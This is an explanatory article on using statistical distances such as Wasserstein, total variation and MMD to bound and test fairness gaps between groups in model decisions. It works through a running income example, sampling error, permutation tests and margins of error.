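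Their interpretation of test functions as people's tastes for different salaries also gives the Gaussian bandwidth a meaning. With a bandwidth of 20 thousand, a raise of 1 thousand adds at most 0.05 units of satisfaction for any taste in the class, and a raise of any size adds at most 1.41. A narrower bandwidth includes people for whom a small raise matters a great deal.

Rychener and colleagues chose a squared MMD because it can be estimated without bias from the small batches of data that neural networks usually learn from. Each batch gives only a rough estimate of the distance between groups, and a biased estimate would make the model correct differences that come from the small batch. Leaving out pairs that match a person with themselves removes the bias, but requires at least two people from each group in every batch. The researchers therefore keep adding people until a batch has enough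 from each group, then correct the accuracy part of the objective for the varying batch sizes.

In a simulated regression task with the biased version and batches of 4, the model stopped improving after about 500 examples. With batches of 50, it reached a better result, but slowly. With the unbiased version, it learned quickly and well from batches of 4. On a dataset about drug use, batch size strongly affected the results under the biased version but hardly affected them under the unbiased version.

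They then compared their method with earlier ones on standard datasets, scoring each by the area under its curve of accuracy against unfairness, where higher is better. The Sinkhorn method, which penalises an approximate Wasserstein distance, has no neural network classification result for the census data.

| Dataset | Rychener and colleagues | Sinkhorn penalty | Time, Rychener and colleagues | Time, Sinkhorn penalty |
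|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.823 | 0.825 | 7 s | 416 s |
| Crime | 0.829 | 0.829 | 8 s | 217 s |
| COMPAS | 0.661 | 0.666 | 10 s | 2,299 s |
| Census income | 0.842 | – | 150 s | – |

The method is far faster than the Sinkhorn penalty, but not fairer or more accurate. Its clearest gain in quality was on the census data, where another neural-network method scored 0.769 in about the same time. On COMPAS, an older linear method beat the linear version of this one, 0.625 to 0.605.

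Rychener and colleagues penalised one distance in training and measured unfairness with another, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. Auditors should also use a different distance from the one the developer penalised. A developer who trains with an MMD penalty and a very wide bandwidth mostly equalises average scores, so an auditor who computes MMD with the same bandwidth would find almost no disparity, even if the score distributions still differed in other ways.

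### Recent alternatives

Much recent work on kernel tests addresses fields other than fairness. Chatalic and colleagues try their test on particle-physics data. Ribero, Schrab and Gretton, in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, build tests from a witness function and several bandwidths, and use them to audit privacy and to check whether a model has forgotten deleted data.

*Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (2025) proposes a measure with a similar name that does not use a kernel. The measure is the largest gap between a subgroup's shares in two distributions, such as the people a model accepts and those it rejects, across every subgroup that protected attributes can define, such as Black women. It also identifies the subgroup with the largest gap, which is easier to act on than a witness function, but it cannot detect differences in income or scores within a subgroup.

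## What a distance between inputs says about a model's decisions

An auditor can calculate an upper limit on the gap between two groups' average scores without running the model. The limit depends on the distance between the groups' inputs and on how steeply the score can change from one person to a similar one.

### The Lipschitz bound

Let $f$ be the model's score and $L$ its Lipschitz constant, the measure of that steepness. Then

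$$\big|\,\mathbb E_P[f]-\mathbb E_Q[f]\,\big|\;\le\; L\times W_1(P,Q).$$

The proof uses a transport plan $\pi$ between the groups. Its rows add up to the first group's shares and its columns to the second group's, so the gap between the two averages is a sum over matched pairs:

$$\mathbb E_P[f]-\mathbb E_Q[f]=\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\,\big(f(x_i)-f(y_j)\big)\;\le\;\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\,L\,d(x_i,y_j).$$

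The last sum is $L$ times the cost of the plan. The bound holds for every plan, including the one with the lowest cost, W1. Swapping the groups gives the same bound in the other direction.

Suppose the lender in the running example approves each applicant with probability equal to their income in thousands divided by 100, so $L$ is 0.01 per thousand. W1 between groups A and B is 20 thousand, so their approval rates can differ by at most 0.01 × 20 = 0.20. The lender approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, so the gap equals this maximum.

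No smaller limit would work for every model with the same Lipschitz constant. This follows from the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem, by which the cost of the cheapest transport plan equals the largest gap that W1's class of test functions can show:

$$W_1(P,Q)=\sup_{\text{Lipschitz constant of } f\,\le\, 1}\big|\,\mathbb E_P[f]-\mathbb E_Q[f]\,\big| .$$

Groups B and C show how a model can reach the limit when neither group has higher incomes throughout the distribution. The rule "income divided by 100" gives them a gap of 0.12, below the limit of 0.16. A lender that prefers middle incomes might instead approve people earning 20, 40, 60 and 80 thousand with probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4. This rule has the same Lipschitz constant, but its gap is 0.16, equal to the limit.

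The same transport plan also limits how far apart the groups' scores can be. Moving a person by some distance changes their score by at most $L$ times that distance, so W1 between scores is at most $L$ times W1 between inputs. For scores from 0 to 1, W1 is the gap in pass rates averaged over all cut-offs, so the average gap has the same limit. If the lender uses income divided by 100 as the score, groups A and C have a gap of 0.4 at cut-offs between 0.6 and 0.8 and no gap elsewhere. The average gap is 0.08, again equal to the limit.

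Feng, Yang and colleagues (2019) build on this result in *Learning Fair Representations via an Adversarial Framework*. They transform people's features into new ones that have a small Wasserstein distance between groups, so that any later model with a modest Lipschitz constant must give the groups similar average scores. To estimate the distance during training, they use a second model, the critic, trained to separate the groups. Their critic is linear, which weakens the guarantee. A linear function can only detect a difference between the groups' average features, so the estimated distance can be near zero while the true W1 is large.

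### Similar people, similar chances

Dwork and colleagues use the Lipschitz condition to define fairness for individuals. A decision system gives each person a probability of each outcome, and the TV between any two people's probabilities must be no larger than the distance between those people. If two applicants are 0.2 apart, their chances of a loan can differ by at most 20 percentage points. Dwork and colleagues would like a regulator or a civil rights organisation to set these distances and publish them so that people can argue about them.

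They then bound how far a system that treats similar people similarly can still violate statistical parity. For two groups, their Theorem 3.3 shows that the parity gap is at most the Earth Mover's distance between the groups, which is W1 with the agreed distances as the ground metric. If no two people are more than 1 apart, the largest possible gap equals the Earth Mover's distance.

The condition at the end matters, as three ways of scaling income differences show for groups A and B.

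| Distance between two people | Largest distance | W1 between A and B | Largest possible parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income difference divided by 100 thousand | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Income difference divided by 60 thousand | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Income difference divided by 20 thousand | 3 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

In the second row, the worst lender approves nobody who earns 20 thousand and everybody who earns 80 thousand, with the chance of approval rising evenly in between. In the third row, a function would have to range from 0 to 3 to produce a gap of 1, but an approval probability can't exceed 1. Any two different incomes are at least 1 apart, so the lender can treat them as differently as it likes, and only TV limits the gap. An auditor can avoid this problem by replacing every distance above 1 with 1. This doesn't change which systems count as fair, and it makes W1 equal to the worst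 gap again, which is 0.4 in the third row.

The theorem also covers decisions with more than two outcomes. Merging all the outcomes that one group receives more often than the other into a single outcome doesn't change the parity gap, so the proof for yes-or-no decisions extends to the general case. The guarantee also holds after further processing. If an advertising network sorts people into categories fairly in this sense, a bank that sees only the categories can't widen the differences in how people are treated by applying its own rule to those categories.

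A change in someone's chances from 1% to 2% is tiny in TV, although it doubles them. Dwork and colleagues therefore also consider a version based on ratios. This version is at least as strict, so W1 still limits the parity gap, but they left open how to calculate the largest possible gap exactly.

### Cut-offs

Most lenders use a cut-off rather than approving people at random. A cut-off has no finite Lipschitz constant because the decision jumps from 0 to 1 between two nearly identical people. The rule "approve incomes of 60 thousand or more" produces a gap of 0.4 between groups A and B, twice the gap under the gradual rule. TV still limits the gap for any model with outputs between 0 and 1, and this rule reaches that limit.

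For groups A and C, the rule "approve incomes of 80 thousand or more" also gives a gap of 0.4, although W1 is only 8 thousand. If people could earn only the four incomes in the example, the Lipschitz bound would still apply. The rule would go from 0 to 1 over 20 thousand, so its Lipschitz constant would be 0.05 per thousand and the bound would be 0.05 × 8 = 0.4. But if the 40% of group C who earn 60 thousand where their counterparts in group A earn 80 thousand got raises to just below the cut-off, W1 would fall almost to zero and the gap would still be 0.4.

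Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025) face the same obstacle in *From Fragile to Certified*. Most standard measures of group fairness count yes-or-no decisions, which flip abruptly at the decision boundary, so existing results for Lipschitz functions don't cover them. They address this by assuming that only a few people are very close to the boundary.

For a single score, an inequality in *Fundamentals of Stein's method* (2011) makes this precise. If the score's density is at most $C$ in one of the two groups, then at every cut-off

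$$\text{gap in pass rates}\;\le\;\sqrt{2\,C\,W_1},$$

where W1 is the distance between the groups' scores. The density is the share of people per unit of score, so a score spread evenly from 0 to 1 has a density of 1. The other group can have any distribution.

The proof replaces the jump with a ramp. To show that the unrestricted group's pass rate can't be much higher than the other's at a cut-off $t$, we use a function that rises evenly from 0 at $t-w$ to 1 at $t$. Its average in the unrestricted group is at least that group's pass rate. Its slope is $1/w$, so its averages in the two groups differ by at most $W_1/w$. In the group with the limited density, its average exceeds the pass rate by at most $Cw/2$, because only people who score between $t-w$ and $t$ contribute to the excess. The gap is therefore at most $W_1/w+Cw/2$, which is smallest at $w=\sqrt{2W_1/C}$. A ramp that starts at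 $t$ gives the same bound in the opposite direction.

The incomes in the running example take only four values, so they have no density. We can give them one by spreading each income evenly over a band 20 thousand wide, so that 80 thousand becomes 70 to 90 thousand. W1 stays at 20 thousand for groups A and B and at 8 thousand for A and C. Group A's density is at most 0.02 per thousand. The inequality then limits the gap to at most 0.89 for A and B and 0.57 for A and C, while the true largest gap is 0.4 for both pairs.

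Gaunt and Li (2022), in *Bounding Kolmogorov distances through Wasserstein and related integral probability metrics*, warn that the inequality usually gives a larger bound than necessary. The worst case can still occur. Suppose one group's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The other group's scores are the same, except that everyone who would have scored between 0.28 and 0.60 gets exactly 0.60, perhaps because assessors round borderline candidates up to the pass mark. W1 is about 0.05, the threshold below which Mougan and colleagues saw no violation of parity, but at a cut-off of 0.60, 40% of the first group pass and 72% of the second.

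Because of the square root, an auditor needs a very small W1 to rule out a modest gap. If the density is at most 1, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.05 at every cut-off requires W1 to be at most 0.00125.

If the cut-off is known, the auditor can get a tighter bound by counting the people near it. With a ramp of width $w$, the gap is at most $W_1/w$ plus the share of one group that scores within $w$ of the cut-off, on whichever side that share is larger. Suppose $W_1$ is 0.005 and 1% of a group scores within 0.1 of the cut-off on each side. The gap is then at most 0.06, even if the scores bunch together elsewhere, whereas the general formula would give 0.20 if the density reached 4 somewhere else. *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations* (2025) relies on a related condition, that a classifier picks its label by a clear margin for all but a small share of texts.

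### How the distances limit one another

An auditor who has computed only one distance can often use it to bound another. W1 is at most TV times the largest distance between any two people. Everyone the two distributions have in common can stay in place, and the rest, a fraction equal to TV, each move at most that largest distance. When the values come in steps, W1 is also at least TV times the smallest step, because everyone who moves has to move at least that far.

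Vayer and Gribonval (2021) show in *Controlling Wasserstein Distances by Kernel Norms with Application to Compressive Statistical Learning* which kernels give an upper bound on MMD in terms of $W_1$. The test functions must all have Lipschitz constants no larger than some fixed number. For a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth $\sigma$, that number is $1/\sigma$, so MMD is at most $W_1/\sigma$.

MMD is also at most twice TV when the kernel gives everyone a similarity of 1 to themselves, as the Gaussian kernel does. The test functions then stay between −1 and 1, so their range is at most twice that of the functions that define TV. The table checks these limits on the running example, with a diameter of 60 thousand, steps of 20 thousand and a bandwidth of 20 thousand.

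| | A and B | A and C | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step × TV (thousands) | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| W1 (thousands) | 20 | 8 | 16 |
| Diameter × TV (thousands) | 24 | 24 | 30 |
| MMD | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| W1 ÷ bandwidth | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 2 × TV | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The Gaussian kernel is never negative, so the factor of 2 can drop to $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. Groups A and C reach this limit at a bandwidth of 2 thousand, where their MMD is 0.57.

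The limit is most useful for finding a lower bound on TV from MMD, because TV is hard to estimate from a sample and MMD is easy. *Which Spaces can be Embedded in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces?* (2023) shows that a reliably large MMD means two distributions are also far apart in TV. For groups A and B, an MMD of 0.49 implies a TV of at least 0.35, and the true TV is 0.4.

A small MMD gives much less information. *Unbalanced Optimal Transport and Maximum Mean Discrepancies* (2023) notes that MMD with a bounded kernel can't bound transport distances when values have no upper limit. For example, the one person in a thousand who earns 8 million raises W1 a great deal and MMD hardly at all. Vayer and Gribonval prove that the problem remains even when values lie in a fixed range. With a smooth kernel such as the Gaussian, no constant multiple of MMD, or of any positive power of it, bounds W1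 for all distributions on a finite number of points. Such a bound needs extra assumptions, such as smooth densities.

### What MMD limits

If a model's score $f$ belongs to the kernel's function space and has norm $\lVert f\rVert$ there, the gap between the groups' average scores is at most $\lVert f\rVert\times\text{MMD}$. This has the same form as the Lipschitz bound, but the norm is harder to interpret than a slope, and few auditors could calculate it for a real model. The Gaussian kernel's space contains only smooth functions, so the bound doesn't apply to a cut-off.

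For each rule below, the last column uses the smallest norm among functions in the space that match the rule at the four incomes, with a bandwidth of 20 thousand. The Lipschitz constants are also calculated from only those four incomes.

| Rule and groups | Actual gap | $L$ × W1 | TV | Norm × MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve with probability income/100, A and B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Approve at 60 thousand or more, A and B | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
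| Approve at 80 thousand or more, A and C | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.49 |

MMD gives the weakest limit in two of the three rows. The norm in that limit also depends on the overall level of the score, which has no effect on the gap. An auditor who wants a guarantee about decisions should use TV or W1, and keep MMD for detecting differences.

Some developers measure dependence between a model's outputs and group membership with HSIC, the kernel measure that shrinks when one group is small. *FairSplit* (2026) proves that the largest parity gap between any two groups is at most a constant times the square root of the HSIC. The two rarest groups determine the constant, which can be large. With two groups, yes-or-no decisions and a kernel that multiplies the decisions, an HSIC of 0.001 corresponds to a gap of 9 percentage points if the groups are equally large, but 25 points if one group makes up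 a tenth of the data.

### How steep real models are

The Lipschitz bound is tighter than the TV bound only when the model's output changes slowly enough as its input changes. For groups A and B, the Lipschitz constant must be below 0.4 ÷ 20 = 0.02 per thousand. Logistic regression, a common model for credit scoring, passes a weighted sum of the features through an S-shaped curve. With income as the only feature, its Lipschitz constant is a quarter of the weight on income. If the weight is 0.1 per thousand, the constant is 0.025 and the Lipschitz bound on the gap is 0.50, compared with a TV bound of 0.40. The true gap is 0.30 when the curve is centred on 60 thousand.

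The exact Lipschitz constant is much harder to compute for neural networks. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, explain that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method is efficient for every large network. They instead calculated a lower bound, the steepest slope at any data point, and an upper bound, the product of the largest factors by which each layer can stretch its input. For ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, the two bounds were about 40 orders of magnitude apart. Even before training, the upper bound was around $10^{27}$.

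A guarantee has to use the upper figure, and $10^{27}$ is too large to guarantee anything useful. The true value is probably close to the lower figure. In a small test with two input features and three classes, Khromov and Singh got a lower figure of 136 and an upper one of 389, and the steepest slope among a million points sampled across the whole input area was 144. For another image classifier, ResNet18, they blended the 1,000 examples with the steepest slopes with one another, and the slopes less than doubled.

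Two other studies found constants far below the upper figure. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that the constants of networks trained on handwritten digits were very close to a simple lower limit. *Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) measured slopes on sets of images and reported a steepest slope of 27.93 for one network, well below the product over the layers.

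But even the realistic constants are too large to help much. With a constant of 144, two groups only 0.007 apart could have average outputs one unit apart. Training makes this worse. In one of Khromov and Singh's networks, the steepest slope grew 63-fold during training. The steepest slopes were near the decision boundary, where small differences between people matter most.

These were mostly image classifiers, and a model with a dozen features about loan applicants may well be less sensitive to changes in its inputs. Developers can also reduce a model's sensitivity on purpose. The 2019 study found lower Lipschitz constants in networks trained to resist small, deliberate changes to their inputs.

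An auditor who can run the model doesn't need any of these limits, since averaging its scores in each group gives the actual gap. The limits are useful when the model is secret, or when a data owner wants a guarantee that covers every model other people may build on the data. In the latter case, the owner would also have to control how steeply those models' scores can change with the inputs.

### Gaps in accuracy

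Two groups can have equal average scores while the model makes larger errors for one of them. Chi, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Accuracy Disparity in Regression*, study models that predict a number and measure error as the average squared difference between the prediction and the true value. Suppose no prediction or true value is further than $M$ from zero. They prove that

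$$\text{error gap}\;\le\;8M^2\,\mathrm{TV}(\text{true values})+3M\,\Delta ,$$

where $\Delta$ is the average difference between the two groups' predictions for people with the same true value.

The TV here is between the groups' true outcomes, such as the amounts they repaid, not their inputs. The data determine this term, so a developer can reduce only $\Delta$. Chi and colleagues use this to design a training method that makes the groups look alike among people with similar outcomes.

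The limit is a weak guarantee. If predictions and true values lie between 0 and 1, no squared error can exceed 1, but the limit's first term exceeds 1 whenever TV is more than 0.125. An auditor who has the true values should compute the errors directly.

### Wrong group labels

Many organisations don't record race, so auditors guess it from names or postcodes. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) show in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* that if a model satisfies parity for the guessed groups, the rate for each true group can differ from the parity rate by at most the TV between the people in that group and the people the auditor assigned to it. If the guessed and true groups are the same size, this TV is at most the share of the group that the auditor mislabelled. An auditor can estimate that share from a small sample of people who have reported their race.

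Suppose groups A and B are equally large, the lender approves incomes of 60 thousand or more, and the auditor mislabels 20% of each group as belonging to the other. Under the limit, each approval rate can be off by up to 20 points, so the gap between them can be off by up to 40. The actual error depends on which people are mislabeled.

| Labels | Approval rate, "A" | Approval rate, "B" | Measured gap |
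|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| 20% wrong, at random | 62% | 38% | 24 points |
| 20% wrong, by wealth | 90% | 10% | 80 points |

Random labelling errors mix the groups and hide part of the gap. In the last row, the auditor infers group from postcode, and so mistakes well-off members of group B for members of group A and poor members of group A for members of group B. These mistakes double the measured gap, which is the largest error the limit permits. An audit should therefore report how often its labels are wrong and also check whether the errors are related to income or to whatever else drives the decision.

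### A changed population

A model that satisfies parity this year may not do so next year, or in another region. For a fixed rule, TV again gives a simple limit: a group's approval rate can change by at most the TV between its old and new inputs. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, derive a different limit that takes the current approval rate into account. For two groups, when the inputs change but people with the same inputs remain equally likely to be qualified, the parity gap grows by at most

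$$\sum_g\sqrt{\beta_g(1-\beta_g)\,V_g},$$

where $\beta_g$ is group $g$'s current approval rate. $V_g$ measures the change in the group's inputs. To compute it, divide the new share of people at each input by the old share, and take the variance of that ratio over the old population.

Suppose everyone in group A who earned 80 thousand now earns 60 thousand, so that group A's incomes match group C's. The ratio is 1 at 20 and 40 thousand, 2.33 at 60 thousand and 0 at 80 thousand, so its variance is 0.93. A lender that approves only people earning 80 thousand or more approved 40% of group A before the change, and the formula's limit on the change in that rate is 0.47. The rate actually falls by 0.40, which is also the TV limit. The formula gives a tighter limit than TV when approval rates are close to 0 or 1, because the factor $\beta_g(1-\beta_g)$ is small there.

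Chen and colleagues also cover the case where the share of qualified people changes but qualified people still look the same. Each group then adds to the gap at most the change in its qualified share times the difference between the model's approval rates for qualified and unqualified people. If a group's qualified share falls by 10 points and the model approves 80% of qualified people and 20% of others, the group adds at most 6 points. A more accurate model has a larger difference between these rates, so its parity is more sensitive to this kind of change.

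They tested both formulas on about 1.6 million US census records, using models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, with sex as the protected attribute. When they applied a model from 2014 to 2018 data from the same state, the limit was higher than the actual change but of the same order of magnitude. When they applied models to other states, the limit on the parity gap was useful only for some choices of cut-off. The limits are loose partly because the formulas ignore direction. If both groups' approval rates rise together, the gap hardly changes, but the formulas add the two changes up.

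### Why a large distance doesn't prove unequal decisions

All of these results are upper bounds on a gap, so none of them shows that a gap exists. Groups A and C have a TV of 0.4, but a cut-off of 60 thousand gives them the same approval rate. A lender that approves everybody, or picks people by lottery, satisfies parity however far apart the groups are. Dwork and colleagues note that treating everyone identically also always meets their condition for individuals.

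To conclude anything from a large distance, an auditor needs to know that the model is also accurate. Chi and colleagues prove that the two groups' average squared errors add up to at least

$$\tfrac12\big(W_1(\text{true values})-W_1(\text{predictions})\big)^2$$

whenever the groups' true values are further apart than their predictions. Suppose a model predicts income, and the incomes of groups A and B are the true values. If the predictions had the same distribution in both groups, the errors would add up to at least 200 in squared thousands. That is a typical error of about 10 thousand in each group. So if the true outcomes differ a lot and the model predicts them well, its predictions must differ between the groups too. This holds for outcomes, and differences in inputs that have nothing to do with the outcome have no such consequence.

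Parity can also conflict with treating similar people similarly when predictions must stay as accurate as possible. Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)Compatibility Between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, study how to adjust a model's predictions to achieve parity with the least loss of accuracy. Under mild assumptions, the best adjustment always breaks the Lipschitz condition unless the predictions already satisfied parity. This is because it has to give different scores to two people who had the same prediction but belong to different groups, and the distance between them is zero. A looser rule, which allows similar people's scores to differ by up to a fixed amount, can be compatible with parity.

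Dwork and colleagues describe an extreme case in which nearly all of a minority is in one cluster of similar people and most of the majority is in another, far away. Requiring both parity and similar treatment of similar people then leaves little choice except to treat everyone alike. They propose requiring similar treatment only within each group. A transport plan matches each minority member to a mix of majority members, and the minority member receives the average of their treatments. The groups' outcomes match as closely as the designer chooses. Similar people in different groups can be treated more differently than the distance between them would allow, but on average the excess is no larger than the average distance between the people the plan matches.

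## Allowing for sampling error and small groups

The running example gives exact shares for each group, but an auditor usually has only a sample of people. Two samples rarely match exactly, even when they come from the same group. Because the distances can't be negative, these chance mismatches don't cancel out, and two identical groups will on average appear some distance apart.

In the first two columns of results below, both samples come from group A, so the true distance is zero. In the last column, one sample comes from group A and the other from group C, so the true W1 is 8 thousand. Each entry is the average over many pairs of samples.

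| People in each sample | TV, A and A | W1, A and A (thousands) | W1, A and C (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.18 | 5.6 | 11.4 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 2.8 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.9 | 8.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 8.2 |

Chance adds most to the measured distance where the groups are alike. It adds to the distance between groups A and C at 20 and 40 thousand, where their shares are the same. Group A is ahead of group B by at least 30 points at every cut-off. Chance rarely reverses a gap that large, so W1 between A and B averages close to 20 thousand even with 25 people in each sample.

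### Error and the number of features

How fast the error in W1 shrinks depends on the number of features. *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (Weed and Bach, 2017) extends a 1960s result by Richard Dudley. If people vary smoothly over $d$ features and $d$ is above 2, W1 between a sample of $n$ people and the population they came from shrinks like $n^{-1/d}$. For a single feature or score, it shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$.

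With many features, the sampling error in the Wasserstein distance shrinks slowly as the sample grows, because a transport plan has to move each member of the population to someone in the sample. If each feature runs from 0 to 1, then $n$ people spread over $d$ features are roughly $n^{-1/d}$ apart. With 1,000 people and 10 features, that gap is about 0.5, half the range of a feature. Halving it takes $2^{10}=1{,}024$ times as many people.

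MMD doesn't have this problem if the kernel is bounded, as the Gaussian kernel is. Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues, in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, quote a bound for the biased estimate. For a kernel with values between 0 and 1, and samples of $m$ and $n$ people, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\big|\widehat{\text{MMD}}{}^2-\text{MMD}^2\big|\;\le\;2\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt m}+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\Big)\Big(1+\ln\frac{2}{\delta}\Big).$$

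The number of features doesn't appear in it. The error shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes 4 times the data.

| Features | Data needed to halve the error in W1 | Data needed to halve the error in MMD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times | 4 times |
| 3 | 8 times | 4 times |
| 5 | 32 times | 4 times |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 4 times |
| 20 | about 1 million times | 4 times |

An auditor with 1,000 people per group and 10 features would need 4,000 per group to halve the error in MMD, and about a million per group to halve it in W1. This is a strong reason to compute W1 on the model's scores, since each person has a single score however many features the model uses.

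The bound on MMD shows how quickly the error shrinks as the groups grow, but it is too loose to use as a margin of error. With 1,000 people per group and 95% confidence, it allows an error of 0.59 in the squared MMD, while the squared MMD between groups A and B is 0.24 and the typical error with that many people is only 0.02. The rate can't be improved. *Minimax Estimation of Kernel Mean Embeddings* (Tolstikhin, Sriperumbudur and Muandet, 2016) proves that no method can estimate a group's average point in the kernel's feature space faster than $n^{-1/2}$ in general, even if the data and the kernel are very smooth.

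Weed and Bach show that how fast the sampling error in W1 shrinks depends on the intrinsic dimension of the data, which can be much smaller than the number of columns. If rent and credit limit are fixed multiples of income, the three columns behave like one. Weed and Bach also show that the error can shrink quickly at first and slowly later. If people fall into a few tight clusters, a small sample is enough to estimate the size of each cluster, and the error shrinks slowly only once what remains comes from differences inside the clusters. So an auditor who sees the error halve when the sample quadruples can't assume that the next fourfold increase will halve it again.

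Weed and Bach also prove that the estimate of W1 stays close to its own average. If no two people are more than 1 apart and each group's sample has 1,000 people, replacing one person changes the estimate by at most 0.001, and its standard deviation is at most about 0.02. Two auditors who draw separate samples will therefore get nearly the same estimate, but with many features both estimates may be far too high, so their agreement isn't evidence of accuracy.

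### A permutation test by hand

A permutation test shows how large a distance can arise by chance in the samples. If the groups have the same distribution, any reshuffling of the labels "A" and "B" was as likely as the arrangement in the data.

Suppose an auditor has incomes of 60, 80 and 80 thousand from one group and 20, 40 and 60 thousand from the other. Sorting each group and pairing the incomes in order gives differences of 40, 40 and 20 thousand, so W1, their mean, is about 33.3 thousand. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six people are assigned to the first group. The table groups these 20 assignments by the W1 each gives.

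| Split of the six incomes | W1 (thousands) | Relabelings |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 40, 60 and 60, 80, 80 | 33.3 | 4 |
| 20, 40, 80 and 60, 60, 80 | 20 | 4 |
| 20, 60, 60 and 40, 80, 80 | 20 | 2 |
| 20, 80, 80 and 40, 60, 60 | 20 | 2 |
| 20, 60, 80 and 40, 60, 80 | 6.7 | 8 |

The first split appears 4 times because the two people who earn 60 thousand can swap groups, and each split counts twice, once for each way of naming the groups. Four of the 20 relabelings give a distance at least as large as the real one, so the p-value is 4/20 = 0.2. This is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the evidence of a difference is weak, although one group earns 33 thousand more on average. The average distance over all 20 relabelings is 17.3 thousand, which is the distance to expect from chance alone with these six people.

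With three people per group, a permutation test cannot give a p-value of 0.05 or lower. There are 20 ways to relabel the people, and each split counts twice because swapping the two groups leaves the distance unchanged. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.1. With four people per group there are 70 relabelings, and the smallest p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03.

Larger samples have too many relabelings to list, so a computer draws perhaps 999 at random. The p-value is the number of these that give a distance at least as large as the real one, plus one, all divided by 1,000. The method works for any distance, and its false-alarm rate is correct even for small samples because the reshuffled estimates have the same upward bias as the real one. If the auditor is comparing people with the same level of a legitimate feature, such as education, the computer should reshuffle labels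 only within each level.

The test assumes that records are independent. If the data contain several applications from the same person, or from members of the same household, the auditor has to keep them together when reshuffling. Otherwise the test counts related records as independent evidence, and its p-values are too small.

Reshuffling repeats the calculation hundreds of times, so fast approximations are useful. Choi and Kim (2026), in *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features*, study one that replaces the kernel with a set of random waves. They prove that if the number of waves is fixed, then for infinitely many pairs of different distributions, the test detects the difference hardly more often than it raises false alarms, however much data it has. The problem disappears if the number of waves grows with the sample size, even very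 slowly.

### Margins of error

A p-value doesn't give the size of a distance. For that, an auditor needs an interval of plausible values. For scores between 0 and 1 there is a simple one, based on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. With probability 97.5%, a sample's cumulative curve is nowhere further from the population's than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 80}{2n}} .$$

For a group of 1,000 people, the margin of error on the cumulative distribution curve is 0.047. W1 is the area between the two groups' curves over a range of length 1, so adding their margins gives a 95% margin of 0.094 for W1. An auditor who measures a W1 of 0.05 can conclude only that the true value is between 0 and 0.144. With 10,000 people per group, the margin for W1 falls to 0.03. These margins hold for every distribution, so they are wider than necessary for most data, but they show how much data an auditor needs before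 a threshold like 0.05 is useful.

An auditor who wants to know whether the distance could be zero should use a permutation test rather than the bootstrap, which many analysts would choose. The bootstrap draws new samples from the data, with replacement, and recomputes the distance each time. It works well when the groups are clearly apart, but it is misleading near zero because redrawing adds more sampling noise to a distance that already includes some. For two samples of 100 people from group A, W1 is 2.8 thousand on average, and the bootstrap values average about 4 thousand. Almost all of the bootstrap values are above zero, so an interval built from them would nearly always exclude zero, the correct answer.

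### Significance and size

With enough people, any difference is statistically significant. If a lender approves 50.0% of one million people in one group and 50.3% of one million in another, chance would produce a gap that large only about twice in 100,000 tries, but few people would call it a serious disparity. If an employer hires 15 of 25 applicants from one group and 10 of 25 from another, the gap is 20 points, but about a quarter of random reshufflings of the group labels produce one at least as large.

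A tiny p-value in the first case doesn't make the gap important, and a large one in the second doesn't show that the employer treats the groups alike. A company that wants to demonstrate fairness should set a tolerance before seeing the data and check that the upper end of the interval is below it. This gives the company a reason to collect more data, whereas only having to avoid a significant result would give it a reason to collect less.

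### Small groups and many pairs

When two groups differ in size, the smaller one determines most of the error. For W1 and TV on a single feature, the distance that chance produces is proportional to $\sqrt{1/m+1/n}$. The W1 between two samples of 100 people each from group A averages 2.8 thousand. Adding 9,900 people to one sample lowers this only to 2.0 thousand, whereas splitting the same 10,100 people evenly would lower it to 0.4 thousand.

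This affects rankings, because a small ethnic group will tend to look further from everyone else than a large one, even if the model treats all groups alike. To rank pairs fairly, an auditor can draw random samples of equal size from every group and average the results over many draws. Or the auditor can print the average reshuffled distance next to each measured one. Subtracting the reshuffled distance from the measured one overcorrects when the groups really are far apart, because the upward bias is then close to zero.

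Comparing many pairs also produces false alarms. Ten groups make 45 pairs, so even if all ten had the same distribution, a test at the 5% level would flag about two pairs on average. The simplest correction divides 0.05 by the number of pairs, so here a pair counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.0011. A test with 999 reshuffles can just meet this threshold, because its smallest possible p-value is 0.001.

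That correction is stricter than necessary because the pairs share groups. Instead, the auditor can reshuffle the labels of all ten groups at once, record the largest of the 45 distances each time, and compare the real distances with these largest values. Most of the largest values would come from pairs that include the smallest groups, so it helps to first divide each pair's distances by that pair's average under reshuffling.

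### Maximum subgroup discrepancy

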